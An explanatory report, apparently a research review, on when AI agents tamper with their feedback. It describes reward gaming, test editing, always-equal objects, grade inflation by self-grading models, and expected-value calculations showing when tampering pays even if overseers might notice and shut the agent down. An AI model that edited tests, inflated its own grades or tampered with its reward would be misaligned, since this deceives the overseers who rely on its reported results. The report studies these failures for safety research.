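# When AI agents are likely to tamper with their feedback

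## What it means to tamper with feedback

An AI agent tampers with its feedback when it interferes with the process that produces or transmits that feedback, so that the feedback it receives no longer matches what its designer intended. Most training methods reinforce whatever behaviour leads to good feedback. Tampering can lead to better feedback than doing the task, so training can reinforce tampering too.

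*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020), a DeepMind paper, introduces the problem with an automated personal assistant that is supposed to be useful to its user. The assistant learns what "useful" means from the user's ratings, or from demonstrations of what the user would do in its place, but its work can also change the user. If it steers the user towards addictive games, the user's tastes may become more predictable and so easier to satisfy, which raises the ratings, even though the user might have objected at the start. A companion paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020), describes a more direct method, in which the assistant gradually turns its user into a person who gives high ratings. In both examples, the assistant tampers with its feedback by influencing the person who provides it, without hacking a computer.

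### Agents, rewards and the secure feedback assumption

An agent is a system that repeatedly receives an observation (a camera image, a message) and takes an action (a motor movement, a keystroke). Its policy is the rule that turns everything it has seen and done so far into probabilities for its next action. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes reinforcement learning as a setting in which the user specifies a function that supplies a number, the reward, at every step. The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible, either on average or with later rewards counting for less. Feedback is a wider term for any information that someone gives an agent to guide its learning, including rewards, approval scores, ratings, test results and demonstrations.

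Rewards are used both to evaluate how well an agent has done and to teach it, and understanding tampering depends on keeping these two uses separate. The true reward is the score that expresses the task the designer intends. It is used only for evaluation, and the agent cannot alter it. The observed reward is the number the agent actually receives. Textbook reinforcement learning treats the two rewards as a single number, which amounts to assuming that nothing the agent does can corrupt its feedback. Kumar and colleagues call this the secure feedback assumption.

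In simulators the assumption is usually harmless, because the reward comes from outside the simulated world and nothing the agent does inside that world can affect it. The assumption fails when the agent and the feedback mechanism are part of the same causally connected world. For example, the assistant can influence its user through what it writes, and a robot's reward sensor can get wet.

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues posted drafts of their two papers on the forum LessWrong, where they said that a common reply to such worries, "but the agent maximized its given reward function", typically assumes the wrong framing. The reply treats the observed reward as the definition of the task. Separating the two rewards makes it clear that an agent can get a very high observed reward and still fail at what the designer asked for.

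### The corrupt feedback MDP

The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that sets the weight given to later rewards. Kumar and colleagues extend the MDP to a corrupt feedback MDP by adding a set of queries, a set of possible feedback, and a corruption function $c$. With the assistant as the agent, one time step runs as follows.

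1. The world is in state $S_t$. The state includes the user, with their current mood, habits and sources of information.
2. The assistant takes an action $A_t$, such as sending a piece of text to an application, and submits a query $K_t$ to whoever provides the feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning the query is simply the action itself: how good was that?
3. The feedback function produces the true feedback, $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$. In the ordinary design $\delta$ equals the true reward function, which for the assistant is the user's satisfaction according to the preferences they had before any manipulation, in an idealised form.
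4. The world moves to state $S_{t+1}$. The action may have changed the user on the way.
5. The assistant receives the observed feedback, $\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$.

Suppose the assistant fills the user's evenings with an addictive game. By their earlier preferences, the user would score such an evening 3 out of 10, but after some weeks they report a 9. The true feedback is 3, the observed feedback is 9, and the corruption function maps the true feedback to the observed feedback, given the user's current state of mind. An assistant that learns only from observed feedback will treat the game as highly successful.

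In the fifth step, the corruption function depends on $S_{t+1}$, the state after the action, so an action can corrupt the feedback about itself. Uesato and colleagues conclude that an agent that gets feedback only on the actions it takes never receives an uncorrupted score for an action that tampers. The feedback function $\delta$ is not part of the corrupt feedback MDP, because the agent's designer can choose it, unlike the corruption function, which is fixed by the environment. The designer could, for example, ask for demonstrations instead of ratings or let the agent query actions it has not taken.

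Without further assumptions, an agent can't work out anything useful about $c$ by itself. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves this for the model's forerunner, the corrupt reward MDP, which covers rewards only. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and take any world with a true reward function and a corruption function. Then build a second world in which every true reward $x$ becomes $1-x$, and the corruption function first undoes this flip and then acts as it did in the first world. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and any behaviour that raises its true reward in one lowers it by the same amount in the other. So if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, every policy has a worst-case shortfall of at least half the largest one possible. The paper gives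 the example of a house robot that gets maximum reward for standing in the shower. The shower may have broken its reward sensor, but the robot can't rule out that the shower reward is correct and the reward for baking cakes is corrupted.

So tampering can't be identified from the rewards alone. Someone has to specify which part of the world is the feedback mechanism and how it should work. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about its own definition of tampering. An ordinary MDP doesn't specify which part of the environment is the reward function, so it doesn't contain enough information to determine whether an agent has tampered with that function.

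### Rewards stored in movable blocks

REALab is a simulation platform that puts the feedback mechanism inside the agent's world. In its tasks, the agent moves an avatar around three-dimensional rooms and picks up apples. All feedback passes through registers rather than a separate reward channel. Registers are objects that store a value in some physical property, and the agent can push, carry or throw them like anything else in the room.

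The main kind of register is a pair of blocks, a base block and an offset block. The system reads the register by taking the difference between the blocks' current positions along one axis. It writes a reward of 1 by placing the offset block one unit from the base block's original position. This difference between reading and writing is deliberate. If the agent knocks the offset block, the corruption is temporary because the next write puts the block back. If the agent shoves the base block two units away from the offset block, the damage is permanent, because later writes still use the base block's original position and every later reading is two units too high.

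An agent can also tamper with other parts of the feedback mechanism. A meter measures something in the simulation, such as the number of apples collected so far, and stores the result in its own register. A program that stands in for the human supervisor uses that reading to write the feedback. An agent that disturbs the meter's register therefore corrupts the information on which the supervisor bases the feedback. The corrupt feedback MDP leaves out this possibility because it applies corruption only to the feedback function's output.

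Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a movable block is a crude model of a person, but maintain that crude models can still show whether an agent design favours tampering. In their reading, each register corresponds to a human who gives feedback, and moving the blocks corresponds to changing that human's preferences or reports. The experimenters can measure corruption exactly, as the gap between the value written to a register and the value read from it afterwards, which is impossible with a real user because nobody has access to the original value. In the Unlock Door task, agents that learned from ordinary rewards ignored the apples and carried the blocks around.

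### Tampering and gaming

Observed reward can also go wrong when the feedback mechanism works perfectly. Everitt and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which an agent found a small lagoon, circled there hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race with a high score. The scoring program ran as written, but it rewarded hitting targets instead of winning. This is reward gaming, in which an agent earns unintended reward from a badly specified reward function while leaving the feedback process intact.

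Another video game, Super Mario World, provides an example of tampering. Certain sequences of moves exploit a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent could in theory use this bug to program a higher score for itself. Even a flawless rule for awarding points wouldn't prevent this, because the score would no longer come from the rule.

Reward hacking covers both gaming and tampering. A designer can wrongly assume that feedback is accurate (as supplied, it represents what the designer wants) or that it is secure (it arrives as supplied). Agents can game inaccurate feedback and tamper with insecure feedback. Leike and colleagues note that better reward functions help against gaming, while tampering calls for stronger protection of the software, hardware and data behind the reward. A single agent may do both. In one of the REALab paper's hypothetical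 examples, an AI manages an economy and receives reward according to a list of economic indicators. It is gaming if it sacrifices something important that the list omits, and tampering if it influences survey methods so that reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment doesn't change.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking differently. It separates flawed reward signals from learning environments with too few constraints, where an agent finds glitches that let it bypass the challenge, though it calls the boundary fuzzy. The second category is wider than tampering because it includes agents that exploit the environment but leave their feedback process intact, such as one that reaches the goal by using a physics bug to slip through a wall.

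### Hard cases

The first borderline case is the robot that gets reward by standing in the shower, where its reward sensor breaks. Everitt and colleagues classified this as sensory error and used a different name for an intelligent agent that hijacks its reward channel. The two seem to differ in intention, but intention is a poor dividing line for predicting when tampering is likely. Training strengthens standing in the shower whether or not the robot represents the sensor as broken, so a robot that first got there by accident will soon go there regularly. The broad definition therefore counts accidental damage as tampering if the agent's own behaviour caused it, and treats a sensor that rusts through by itself as an ordinary fault.

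Nobody has settled whether it counts as tampering if the sensor fails but would have lasted had the robot wiped it now and then. Kumar and colleagues write, "We do not have a principled way to distinguish" active tampering from a failure to preserve the conditions that the mechanism needs in order to work. They can measure how much corruption occurs under a given policy, but this measure needs careful interpretation. An agent may corrupt feedback that is irrelevant to its task and still perform well, or knock over a register while exploring at random. They therefore recommend looking at the amount of corruption and the true reward together, and comparing both with a baseline agent.

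Everitt and colleagues (2021) tried to define tampering by having the designer list the conditions under which the reward function should be correct. The agent tampers if it causes one of those conditions to fail. In their toy example, the agent starts with a faulty reward function, which the user corrects if the agent passes by. Walking around the user to avoid the correction counts as tampering, even though the agent hasn't altered anything. The definition settles some cases of omission, but it depends on the designer's list being complete. If the designer forgets to list that the sensor must stay dry, the definition doesn't count getting it wet as tampering.

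Feedback can be corrupted for several reasons, so it helps to distinguish the opportunity, the incentive and the propensity to tamper. An agent has an opportunity if some sequence of actions available to it would change its feedback. A learning rule or objective creates an incentive if tampering scores higher under it than doing the intended task. Propensity is how often a particular trained model tampers when it has the opportunity. By itself, an observed case of corruption proves only that the agent had an opportunity.

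For coding agents, the distinction between tampering and gaming applies to individual lines of a program. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes *repository-level* training tasks, which give the agent a software project with a known bug and base its reward on tests that fail before the repair and pass after it. The paper groups several known tricks together as reward hacking: modifying or deleting tests, special-casing the test inputs, and exiting early with a signal of success. An agent that edits the tests has tampered. An agent that exits early has arguably tampered too, because the evaluation then reports a success that was never verified. An agent that hard-codes the expected answers is gaming, because the tests ran as written and checked what they were built to check, but there were too few of them to distinguish a lookup table from a solution.

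Studies often report tampering and gaming as a single figure. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered unit tests (small programs that check a piece of code) so that they contradicted the written specification, and told agents to follow the specification. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks built from real software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 54% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in 50%, but the mix of tampering and gaming differed greatly. When another model sorted the successful cheats into four types, more than 79% of those by Claude models involved modifying the tests. GPT-5 used all four types, each in more than 14% of its cheats. The agents were not being trained during the study, so these results measure the propensities of finished models from 2025.

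Making the test files read-only helps separate tampering from gaming. It worked well against Claude Opus 4.1 but had no effect on special-casing. It also left a trick that is harder to classify. Some agents returned a custom object that counts as equal to anything, so a test that checks whether the result is 5 passes. The test file is intact, and restoring the original copy would change nothing, which suggests gaming. But the comparison inside the test now runs the agent's own code and no longer compares anything. If the process that produces the feedback includes the comparison as well as the file, this is tampering. That seems the better reading, though calling it gaming isn't an obvious mistake.

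*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar question. In its arithmetic puzzle, a model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it may edit both the file that holds the puzzle and the file that tests the answer. *Countdown-Code* counts an answer as a hack when it passes the test but earns zero true reward, which is computed from the original puzzle and hidden from the model during training. One model, first trained on examples that included a few cheats, hacked in 96.3% of its answers, almost always by rewriting the test. A smaller model, trained only by reinforcement learning, hacked in 60.7% of its answers by changing the target to a number it could reach, without altering the test.

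The model edited the file where its answer belonged and left the evaluating code untouched. But the test took the target from that file, so changing the target altered the reward function's information about the problem. This fits a category in Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper, tampering with the reward function's inputs, and by that standard both percentages measure tampering.

Under Kumar and colleagues' definition, permanently changing the feedback function and nudging a single score both count as tampering, because if the agent observes the same feedback at every step, it makes no difference whether something altered the function once or altered its output each time. An assistant tampers with its feedback whether it flatters a user into one generous rating or changes the user's taste for life. Duration does affect how much an agent gains from tampering and how far the damage spreads.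 *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) looks at agents that rewrite their own harness, the program that runs a model and connects it to its tools. These agents keep their modifications from one round to the next, so a corrupted component can distort every later round, and further changes build on it.

### Older names

The literature also uses other terms for these ideas. The oldest is wireheading, named after a 1954 experiment in which rats could activate a wire to the pleasure centres of their own brains, and neglected to eat in order to do so. The term describes agents that seize their reward signal, and it is still in use. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies it to language models that grade their own output. The delusion box, from a paper by Ring and Orseau, is an imaginary device that lets an agent modify its own observations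 to get the illusion of maximal reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes it as in a sense a formal version of wireheading. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turned the idea into a "self-delusion function" from inner reward to observed reward, which is recognisably an early corruption function.

The 2017 paper's term "reward corruption" can mislead readers because it covers both gaming, as in the boat race, and tampering, as in the hijacked reward channel.

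Everitt and colleagues use "feedback tampering" narrowly, to mean influencing how a reward function is trained or updated. For example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that makes the reward permanently maximal. In the broad sense, the term also covers altering sensors, editing tests and manipulating users. The broad sense suits a question about likelihood because a learning rule that responds only to observed feedback cannot distinguish between these cases.

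Because the meanings are mixed, evidence about different behaviors can end up grouped together. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists two studies under reward hacking, one on specification gaming in reasoning models and one on models that rewrote their own reward functions. The review calls it a critical limitation that the two studies measure related but distinct phenomena.

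### When tampering should be likely

In 2018, Leike and colleagues called the existing examples of tampering somewhat contrived. Two years later, the REALab paper explained when to expect tampering in the future, but its examples were also mainly hypothetical. The coding results show that at least one form of tampering, editing the tests, has since become common in experiments where the agent is able to edit them, but they don't show that the REALab paper was right about the causes.

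Kumar and colleagues hold that tampering is likely when the agent's environment makes it easy, or even hard to avoid, and something in the agent's design, such as its observed feedback or its formal objective, also favours it.

On this account, how easily an agent can tamper with its feedback depends on how much a single action can change in the world and how well the designer has isolated the feedback mechanism. It also depends on whether the agent's actions can influence the data it learns from, which they cannot if all learning happens beforehand on data that someone else collected. The last factor is coupling, the degree to which doing the task requires contact with parts of the feedback mechanism. Coupling makes tampering easier for the personal assistant, because it cannot do its job without talking to the person who rates it.

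Whether the design favours tampering depends first on how much tampering would change the observed feedback, and for how long. Replacing the rating system with one that always returns the maximum would raise the assistant's observed feedback more, and for longer, than making a user slightly happier. The answer also depends on what kind of feedback the agent gets and how the learning algorithm uses it.

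A more capable agent can more easily find a way to tamper and recognise when tampering would raise its observed feedback. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect tampering to become more likely as agents improve, unless designers build agents that have no incentive to tamper.

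## When tampering pays more than the task

A learning rule that maximises observed reward favours tampering when tampering brings in more observed reward than the task does. The comparison covers all future rewards, so it depends on how much tampering adds to each reward, how soon the higher rewards begin and how long they continue, as well as on the discount factor $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. These calculations describe the policy that would collect the most reward, but trained models may not pursue reward at all.

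### A case where tampering always pays

Africa and Ting prove in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* that under three assumptions the best policy tampers at every step. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, calculated from its observations because the true state of the world is hidden. Most of its actions can change an observation only by changing the world, as when a robot bakes a better cake and its sensor registers a better cake. Africa and Ting call these actions task-focused. One further action, $a_w$, changes the observation directly. They assume that:

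- $a_w$ always brings an expected observed reward of 1, the maximum;
- every task-focused action brings an expected observed reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1;
- the agent can take $a_w$ in every state.

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. The lemma is that $Q(s,a_w)$ is greater than $Q(s,a)$ for every task-focused action $a$. The proof takes five steps.

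1. An agent that takes $a_w$ at every step expects a total of $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$.
2. No policy can collect more, because no single reward exceeds 1. The best achievable total is therefore $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ from every state.
3. If the agent tampers now and acts optimally afterwards, it expects 1 now and $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ later.
4. If it takes a task-focused action now, it expects at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ later.
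5. Subtracting the second total from the first gives

$$Q(s,a_w)-Q(s,a)\;\ge\;\left(1+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}}>0.$$

The later rewards cancel because the agent can start tampering at the next step no matter what it does now. The lemma therefore holds for every discount factor below 1, including $\gamma = 0$, which describes a myopic agent that counts only its immediate reward.

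An agent loses at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$ by doing one honest step before tampering at every later step. An agent that never tampers loses at least $(1-r_{\text{task}})/(1-\gamma)$, which is a hundred times as much when $\gamma = 0.99$.

### How much the assumptions matter

The proof would still work if tampering brought less than the maximum reward. For example, if tampering brought 0.8 in every state and no other action brought more than 0.6, the same five steps would give an advantage of at least 0.2. But tampering must keep bringing reward each time the agent repeats it. If the reward were relief from hunger, and the agent could switch its hunger off, pressing the switch again would bring no reward and the argument would fail.

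The lemma assumes that honest work earns less than the maximum reward, and the size of that gap determines the advantage it guarantees for tampering. If the best honest action earns 0.99, the guaranteed advantage is only 0.01, and if it earns the full 1, there is none. An agent that can do its task almost perfectly therefore has little to gain from tampering. But $r_{\text{task}}$ is an upper bound on the honest reward across all states, so an agent that usually does well can still gain a lot by tampering in the occasional state where it fails.

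Constant availability is the least realistic of the three. A robot has to walk to the shower before the water can break its reward sensor, and a coding agent has to find the test file before it can edit it. Everitt and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on corrupted rewards, made a weaker assumption, that the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time and can stay where it is. They constructed a set of possible worlds, each with at most two corrupt states, in which a reward-maximising agent can do almost as badly as possible. If corruption could affect any of $n$ states, the agent's long-run average loss of true reward in the worst of these worlds is $1-1/n$ per step, or 0.99 for a hundred states. The agent finds the state with the highest observed reward and stays there, although the true reward in that state is the lowest.

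In that theorem, reward lost on the way to the corrupt state doesn't affect the agent's average, because the average runs over unlimited time and the contribution of any finite period shrinks to zero. For an agent that discounts later rewards, the loss does count, and it may exceed the gain from reaching the corrupt state.

### Delay, failure and short-lived effects

An example invented for this report shows how much reward an agent can give up by trying to tamper. The agent earns $r$ per step by honest work, or it can spend $k$ steps trying to tamper and earn nothing during them. With probability $p$ the attempt succeeds, and the agent then earns $R$ per step forever. If it fails, the agent goes back to earning $r$ per step from the task.

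Honest work is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$. The attempt to tamper is worth the average of the two outcomes, discounted by $k$ steps, or $\gamma^k\,(pR+(1-p)r)/(1-\gamma)$. Both expressions contain the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, so tampering wins when

$$\gamma^k\,\bigl(pR+(1-p)r\bigr) > r.$$

Let honest work pay 1 per step and successful tampering 10, with ten unpaid steps and an even chance of success. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the left side is 1.92, so tampering is worth nearly twice as much as the task. At $\gamma = 0.5$ it is about 0.005, and the agent does far better to keep working. Rearranging the inequality gives the probability of success at which the two options are equal:

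$$p^* = \frac{r\,(\gamma^{-k}-1)}{R-r}.$$

This break-even probability is about 0.21 at $\gamma = 0.9$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the formula gives a number far above 1, so even guaranteed success would come too late to be worth waiting for.

The effect may also wear off. If successful tampering pays $R$ for only $m$ steps, after which the agent returns to honest work, the condition becomes

$$\gamma^k\,\bigl(r+p(R-r)(1-\gamma^m)\bigr) > r.$$

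With the same numbers and $\gamma = 0.9$, five steps of inflated reward fall just short and six are enough.

| Discount factor | Left side with permanent effect, $p=0.5$ | Break-even $p$ with permanent effect | Shortest effect that pays, $p=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | none | none |
| 0.9 | 1.92 | 0.21 | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 4.97 | 0.012 | 3 steps |

The discount factor matters a great deal. On the numbers in the last row, an agent that plans over hundreds of steps should attempt a tamper that fails 98 times in 100, because a failure loses it only the ten steps it spent trying. If failure ended all further reward, say because an overseer noticed and shut the agent down, the break-even probability would rise from 0.21 to 0.29 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and from about 0.01 to 0.11 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A penalty for failed attempts therefore makes much more difference to an agent with a long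 horizon.

In the example, the agent already knows $k$, $p$ and $R$. A learning agent has to estimate them, usually by trial and error, and it may never find a ten-step sequence that gives no reward until the end.

### Effectiveness and stability

Kumar and colleagues say the likelihood of tampering depends partly on its "effectiveness and stability", meaning how large its effect is, how quickly the effect arrives and how long it lasts. In the example, effectiveness is the gap between $R$ and $r$ and how quickly the agent obtains it, and stability is $m$.

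In Kumar and colleagues' Unlock Door task, an agent can change its observed reward by moving blocks. A small apple gives a reward of 1, and a large apple behind the door gives 10 and ends the episode. Ignoring discounting, permanently shifting the base block by two units brings more observed reward than the large apple after only six steps. An agent that knocks the offset block instead has to keep interfering to get as much. Kumar and colleagues say their ordinary reward-learning agent ignored the apples because moving the blocks changed the observed reward by far more than the apples could.

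Kumar and colleagues point out that designers may find large and lasting effects easier to restrict in advance, which makes them harder for the agent to achieve, although they remain the more attractive target for any search or planning that optimises observed feedback. In the example, a designer who protects the rating system raises $k$ or lowers $p$, while $R$ and $m$ stay high.

Suppose the personal assistant can tamper in two ways at $\gamma = 0.9$. Replacing the rating system, as already described, has a left side of 1.92. Flattering the user takes one step without reward, works nine times in ten and permanently raises the reward from 1 to 1.5, which gives a left side of 1.31. The assistant therefore gets more from replacing the system. If better security cuts the chance of replacing it from 0.5 to 0.1, the left side for that option falls to 0.66 and it no longer beats honest work, but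 flattery still does. Protection against the most damaging kind of tampering can therefore leave an incentive for a milder kind, which may also be harder to notice.

Duration matters especially for agents that rewrite their own harness, because their changes persist. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* therefore looks for tampering in the successive changes to the agent's code. Earlier benchmarks checked only whether an agent cheated on a given task, so they could not measure $m$.

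### Models that grade their own work

When a model sets its own reward, the lemma's assumptions hold almost exactly. Africa and Ting describe such a model as choosing a response $y$ and a grade $g$ between 0 and 1 together, and receiving $g$ as its reward. It can always give itself a 1 without penalty. If it grades imperfect work honestly, it earns less than 1 on average, so by the lemma it should inflate its grades.

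Africa and Ting tested this on two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, or summarised news articles in one sentence. The external score for a summary was ROUGE, which measures its overlap with a reference summary. Each training run had 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In each round, the model produced an output and received a reward. The training algorithm then made that output more probable if its reward was above the running average of earlier rewards, and less probable if it was below.

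The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the model only did the task, and its reward was the external score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but its reward was still the external score. In the self-grade condition, the model's grade was its reward.

On summarisation, Llama-3.1-8B soon earned a reward of about 0.95 in the self-grade condition, while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 on this task when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't.

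Comparing the control and honest conditions isolates the effect of asking for a grade. The honest and self-grade conditions share the same two-step prompt and differ only in whether the grade determines the reward, so the comparison between them is the relevant one for tampering. The 0.55 inflation in the honest condition is ordinary overconfidence, since the grade there isn't feedback. Giving the model control of its reward adds about 0.37, which is substantial but smaller than the overconfidence already present without any incentive.

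The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. In the self-grade condition, the quality of the summary affected the reward only through the model's own grade, so once the model gave itself full marks, training no longer taught it to summarise. Low accuracy could reflect this lack of training as much as a turn away from the task. The lemma doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it treats tampering and working as alternatives, but a self-grading model can write a good answer and still give itself a 1. Mistral-7B did roughly this on arithmetic, keeping an accuracy of 0.75 while inflating its grades.

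### Ambiguous tasks or low scores

Grade inflation in the self-grade condition was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20, than for summaries. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguity explains the difference. When a good score for a summary is uncertain, a model gains more from a guaranteed top grade and may learn this earlier in training.

A simpler explanation is that the measure has a ceiling. No grade can exceed 1, so inflation cannot exceed 1 minus the accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly and always gives itself full marks shows an inflation of 0.20. A smaller figure for reviews is therefore compatible with equally thorough tampering.

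*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) helps separate ambiguity from low scores. Zhou trained models on their own verdicts about whether an answer was correct, and measured the gap between the share of answers the judge accepted and the share that were right. This gap, too, can be at most 1 minus the accuracy, which it reaches when the judge accepts every answer. The models could mislead the judge with their answers but couldn't set the grade directly, so Zhou's figures measure gaming of an unreliable judge more than tampering.

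The main task was school mathematics with whole-number answers, so correctness was unambiguous. Zhou lowered accuracy by making a 4-billion-parameter model answer without reasoning first. Training then raised the judge's acceptance rate from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed at about 0.20, a gap of 0.74 out of a possible 0.79. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy started at 0.84 and the gap was only 0.09. Low accuracy can therefore lead to a large gap even on an unambiguous task. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the acceptance rate didn't inflate, which ties the effect to the reward rather than to training in general.

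Africa and Ting acknowledge that testing two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters can establish only a little. Larger models might resist inflating their grades, or inflate them more subtly. The experiment also made tampering as easy as possible, because the prompt asked for a grade and the highest grade took no more effort than any other. It doesn't show how models behave when tampering takes many steps or often fails.

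A run of 500 rounds also can't show what happens later. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's work. In the self-evaluation runs, the model's accuracy rose at first but collapsed much later while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to make the evaluator say yes to wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator correct answers for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Like Zhou's, this result concerns gaming an evaluator.

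### When honest reward is scarce

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) varied the reward for honest work more directly, and every hack they counted was tampering. They trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems. A solution earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it.

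Both models tried this from the start, but most attempts failed because the rewritten tests still contained real checks that the models' own solutions couldn't pass. After about ten training steps, the models went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could never fail, and tampering became their main approach. Wu and Tang saw the same sequence in five separate runs of each model.

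Rewriting the test earned no more reward than solving the task correctly. But the models seldom found a correct solution, so honest attempts earned much less on average than tampering. A model's incentive to tamper during training therefore depends on how much reward its honest attempts currently earn, even if a correct solution would earn a high reward.

Wu and Tang tested this explanation in two ways. When they used easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them and never went back to tampering, but the smaller model, which solved fewer, still returned to it. They then limited how many correct solutions could count towards each model update, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. The lower the limit, the sooner tampering took over in both models. The second test is more convincing because the problems stayed the same. But it changed how much the models learned from correct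 solutions, while the reward for each one did not change.

### A price on tampering

If an agent gains only a little from tampering, a small penalty should be enough to stop it. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this with a reward that runs out once the agent's needs are met. A simulated agent in a small grid world had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also had three needs that grew over time, and its reward at each step was the drop in its overall level of need. Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

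The agent can use this action at any time, but it can't keep gaining reward by repeating it. A second press straight after the first earns nothing, and if the agent waits for its needs to grow, it loses as much reward during the wait as the next press gives back. Over an episode, the total reward for relief equals the starting level of need minus the final level, which is at most 0.75. In all 200 sampled layouts of the grid, Metoyer found a way to reach the goal that earned more than this. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy pressed once or twice and still reached the goal, and pressing added only 0.012 or 0.048 to its total reward, depending on how fast the needs grew. It stopped pressing altogether once the penalty for each press exceeded 0.0114 or 0.035.

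The trained agents did much worse than this policy. They learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with the extra action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Their behaviour stayed close to random, so they had neither learned the task nor found anything that earned more reward. Metoyer therefore attributes the failure to the learner and not to the reward, though he calculated the returns for the sampled layouts only after the experiments. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, just below the lower threshold, the agents learned the task in 3 of 20 runs. With a penalty of 0.1, well above both thresholds, they learned it in every run.

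## How easily the agent can reach its feedback mechanism

An agent can have a strong incentive to tamper with its feedback and never do so because it can't find a way. How easily it can find one depends on how much each action does, how isolated the feedback mechanism is and where the agent's training data comes from. These factors vary independently. For example, a robot that moves one joint at a time may share a room with its reward sensor, while an agent with very powerful commands may have no connection to the computer that scores it.

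### The size of an action

Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent's chance of tampering with its feedback mechanism while exploring at random depends on the "size" of its actions, meaning how much one action can change in the world. Suppose the mechanism is built so carefully that only ten particular moves in a row can disturb it. If the agent chooses at random among eight moves at each step, it will produce that sequence about once in a billion attempts. If it instead chooses among 50 high-level commands, each of which starts a ready-made routine, and one of those routines includes the ten moves, it will start that routine about once in 50 choices.

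Kumar and colleagues consider two kinds of agent. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy chooses among skills that a lower-level policy carries out. In other systems, the agent instructs a controller that has already learned to pursue goals within a narrow domain. In either design, one command in an otherwise nearly optimal run can start a long episode of tampering, even though the agent that gave the command never had to discover the individual steps.

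Large actions also bring the reward for tampering sooner. In the earlier example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 had no reason to spend ten steps without reward on an attempt, even one certain to succeed. If a single command replaces those ten steps, the break-even probability of success falls to 0.11.

An agent that learns by trial and error must come across tampering before it can learn that tampering pays. Kumar and colleagues saw this in REALab, where agents could complete their tasks without noticing the registers or finding out that they could move. When the registers were too far from the apples, the agents didn't explore enough to learn that tampering was possible, so the researchers had to adjust the distances in several experiments. They give no figures for how tampering varied with distance. In any test of this kind, an agent that hasn't tampered may still have an incentive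 to do so but never have come near the registers.

Language models rarely have to search so blindly. They have read a lot of code, so they know what a test file is and where programmers usually keep one, and they can list a folder or overwrite a file with a single command. But how hard the feedback mechanism is to reach still matters. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word, and gave them access to a simulated file system that contained the answer. The file with the answer became harder to find over six levels. At the easiest level, the prompt gave its location. At the next levels, the file was in the home folder, then deeper in the file system among decoys. At the hardest level, the researchers encrypted it and kept the key in another folder.

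Each of five models played 30 times at each level. Three opened the file less often as it became harder to find. The other two, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, always opened it when the prompt gave its location and never did otherwise. Reading an answer leaves the scoring process intact, so these figures measure gaming rather than tampering. They also count every time a model opened the file, whether or not it used the answer. But they show in language models what Kumar and colleagues saw with distant registers, that an opportunity has little effect on an agent that doesn't find it.

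### Feedback gathered while the agent acts

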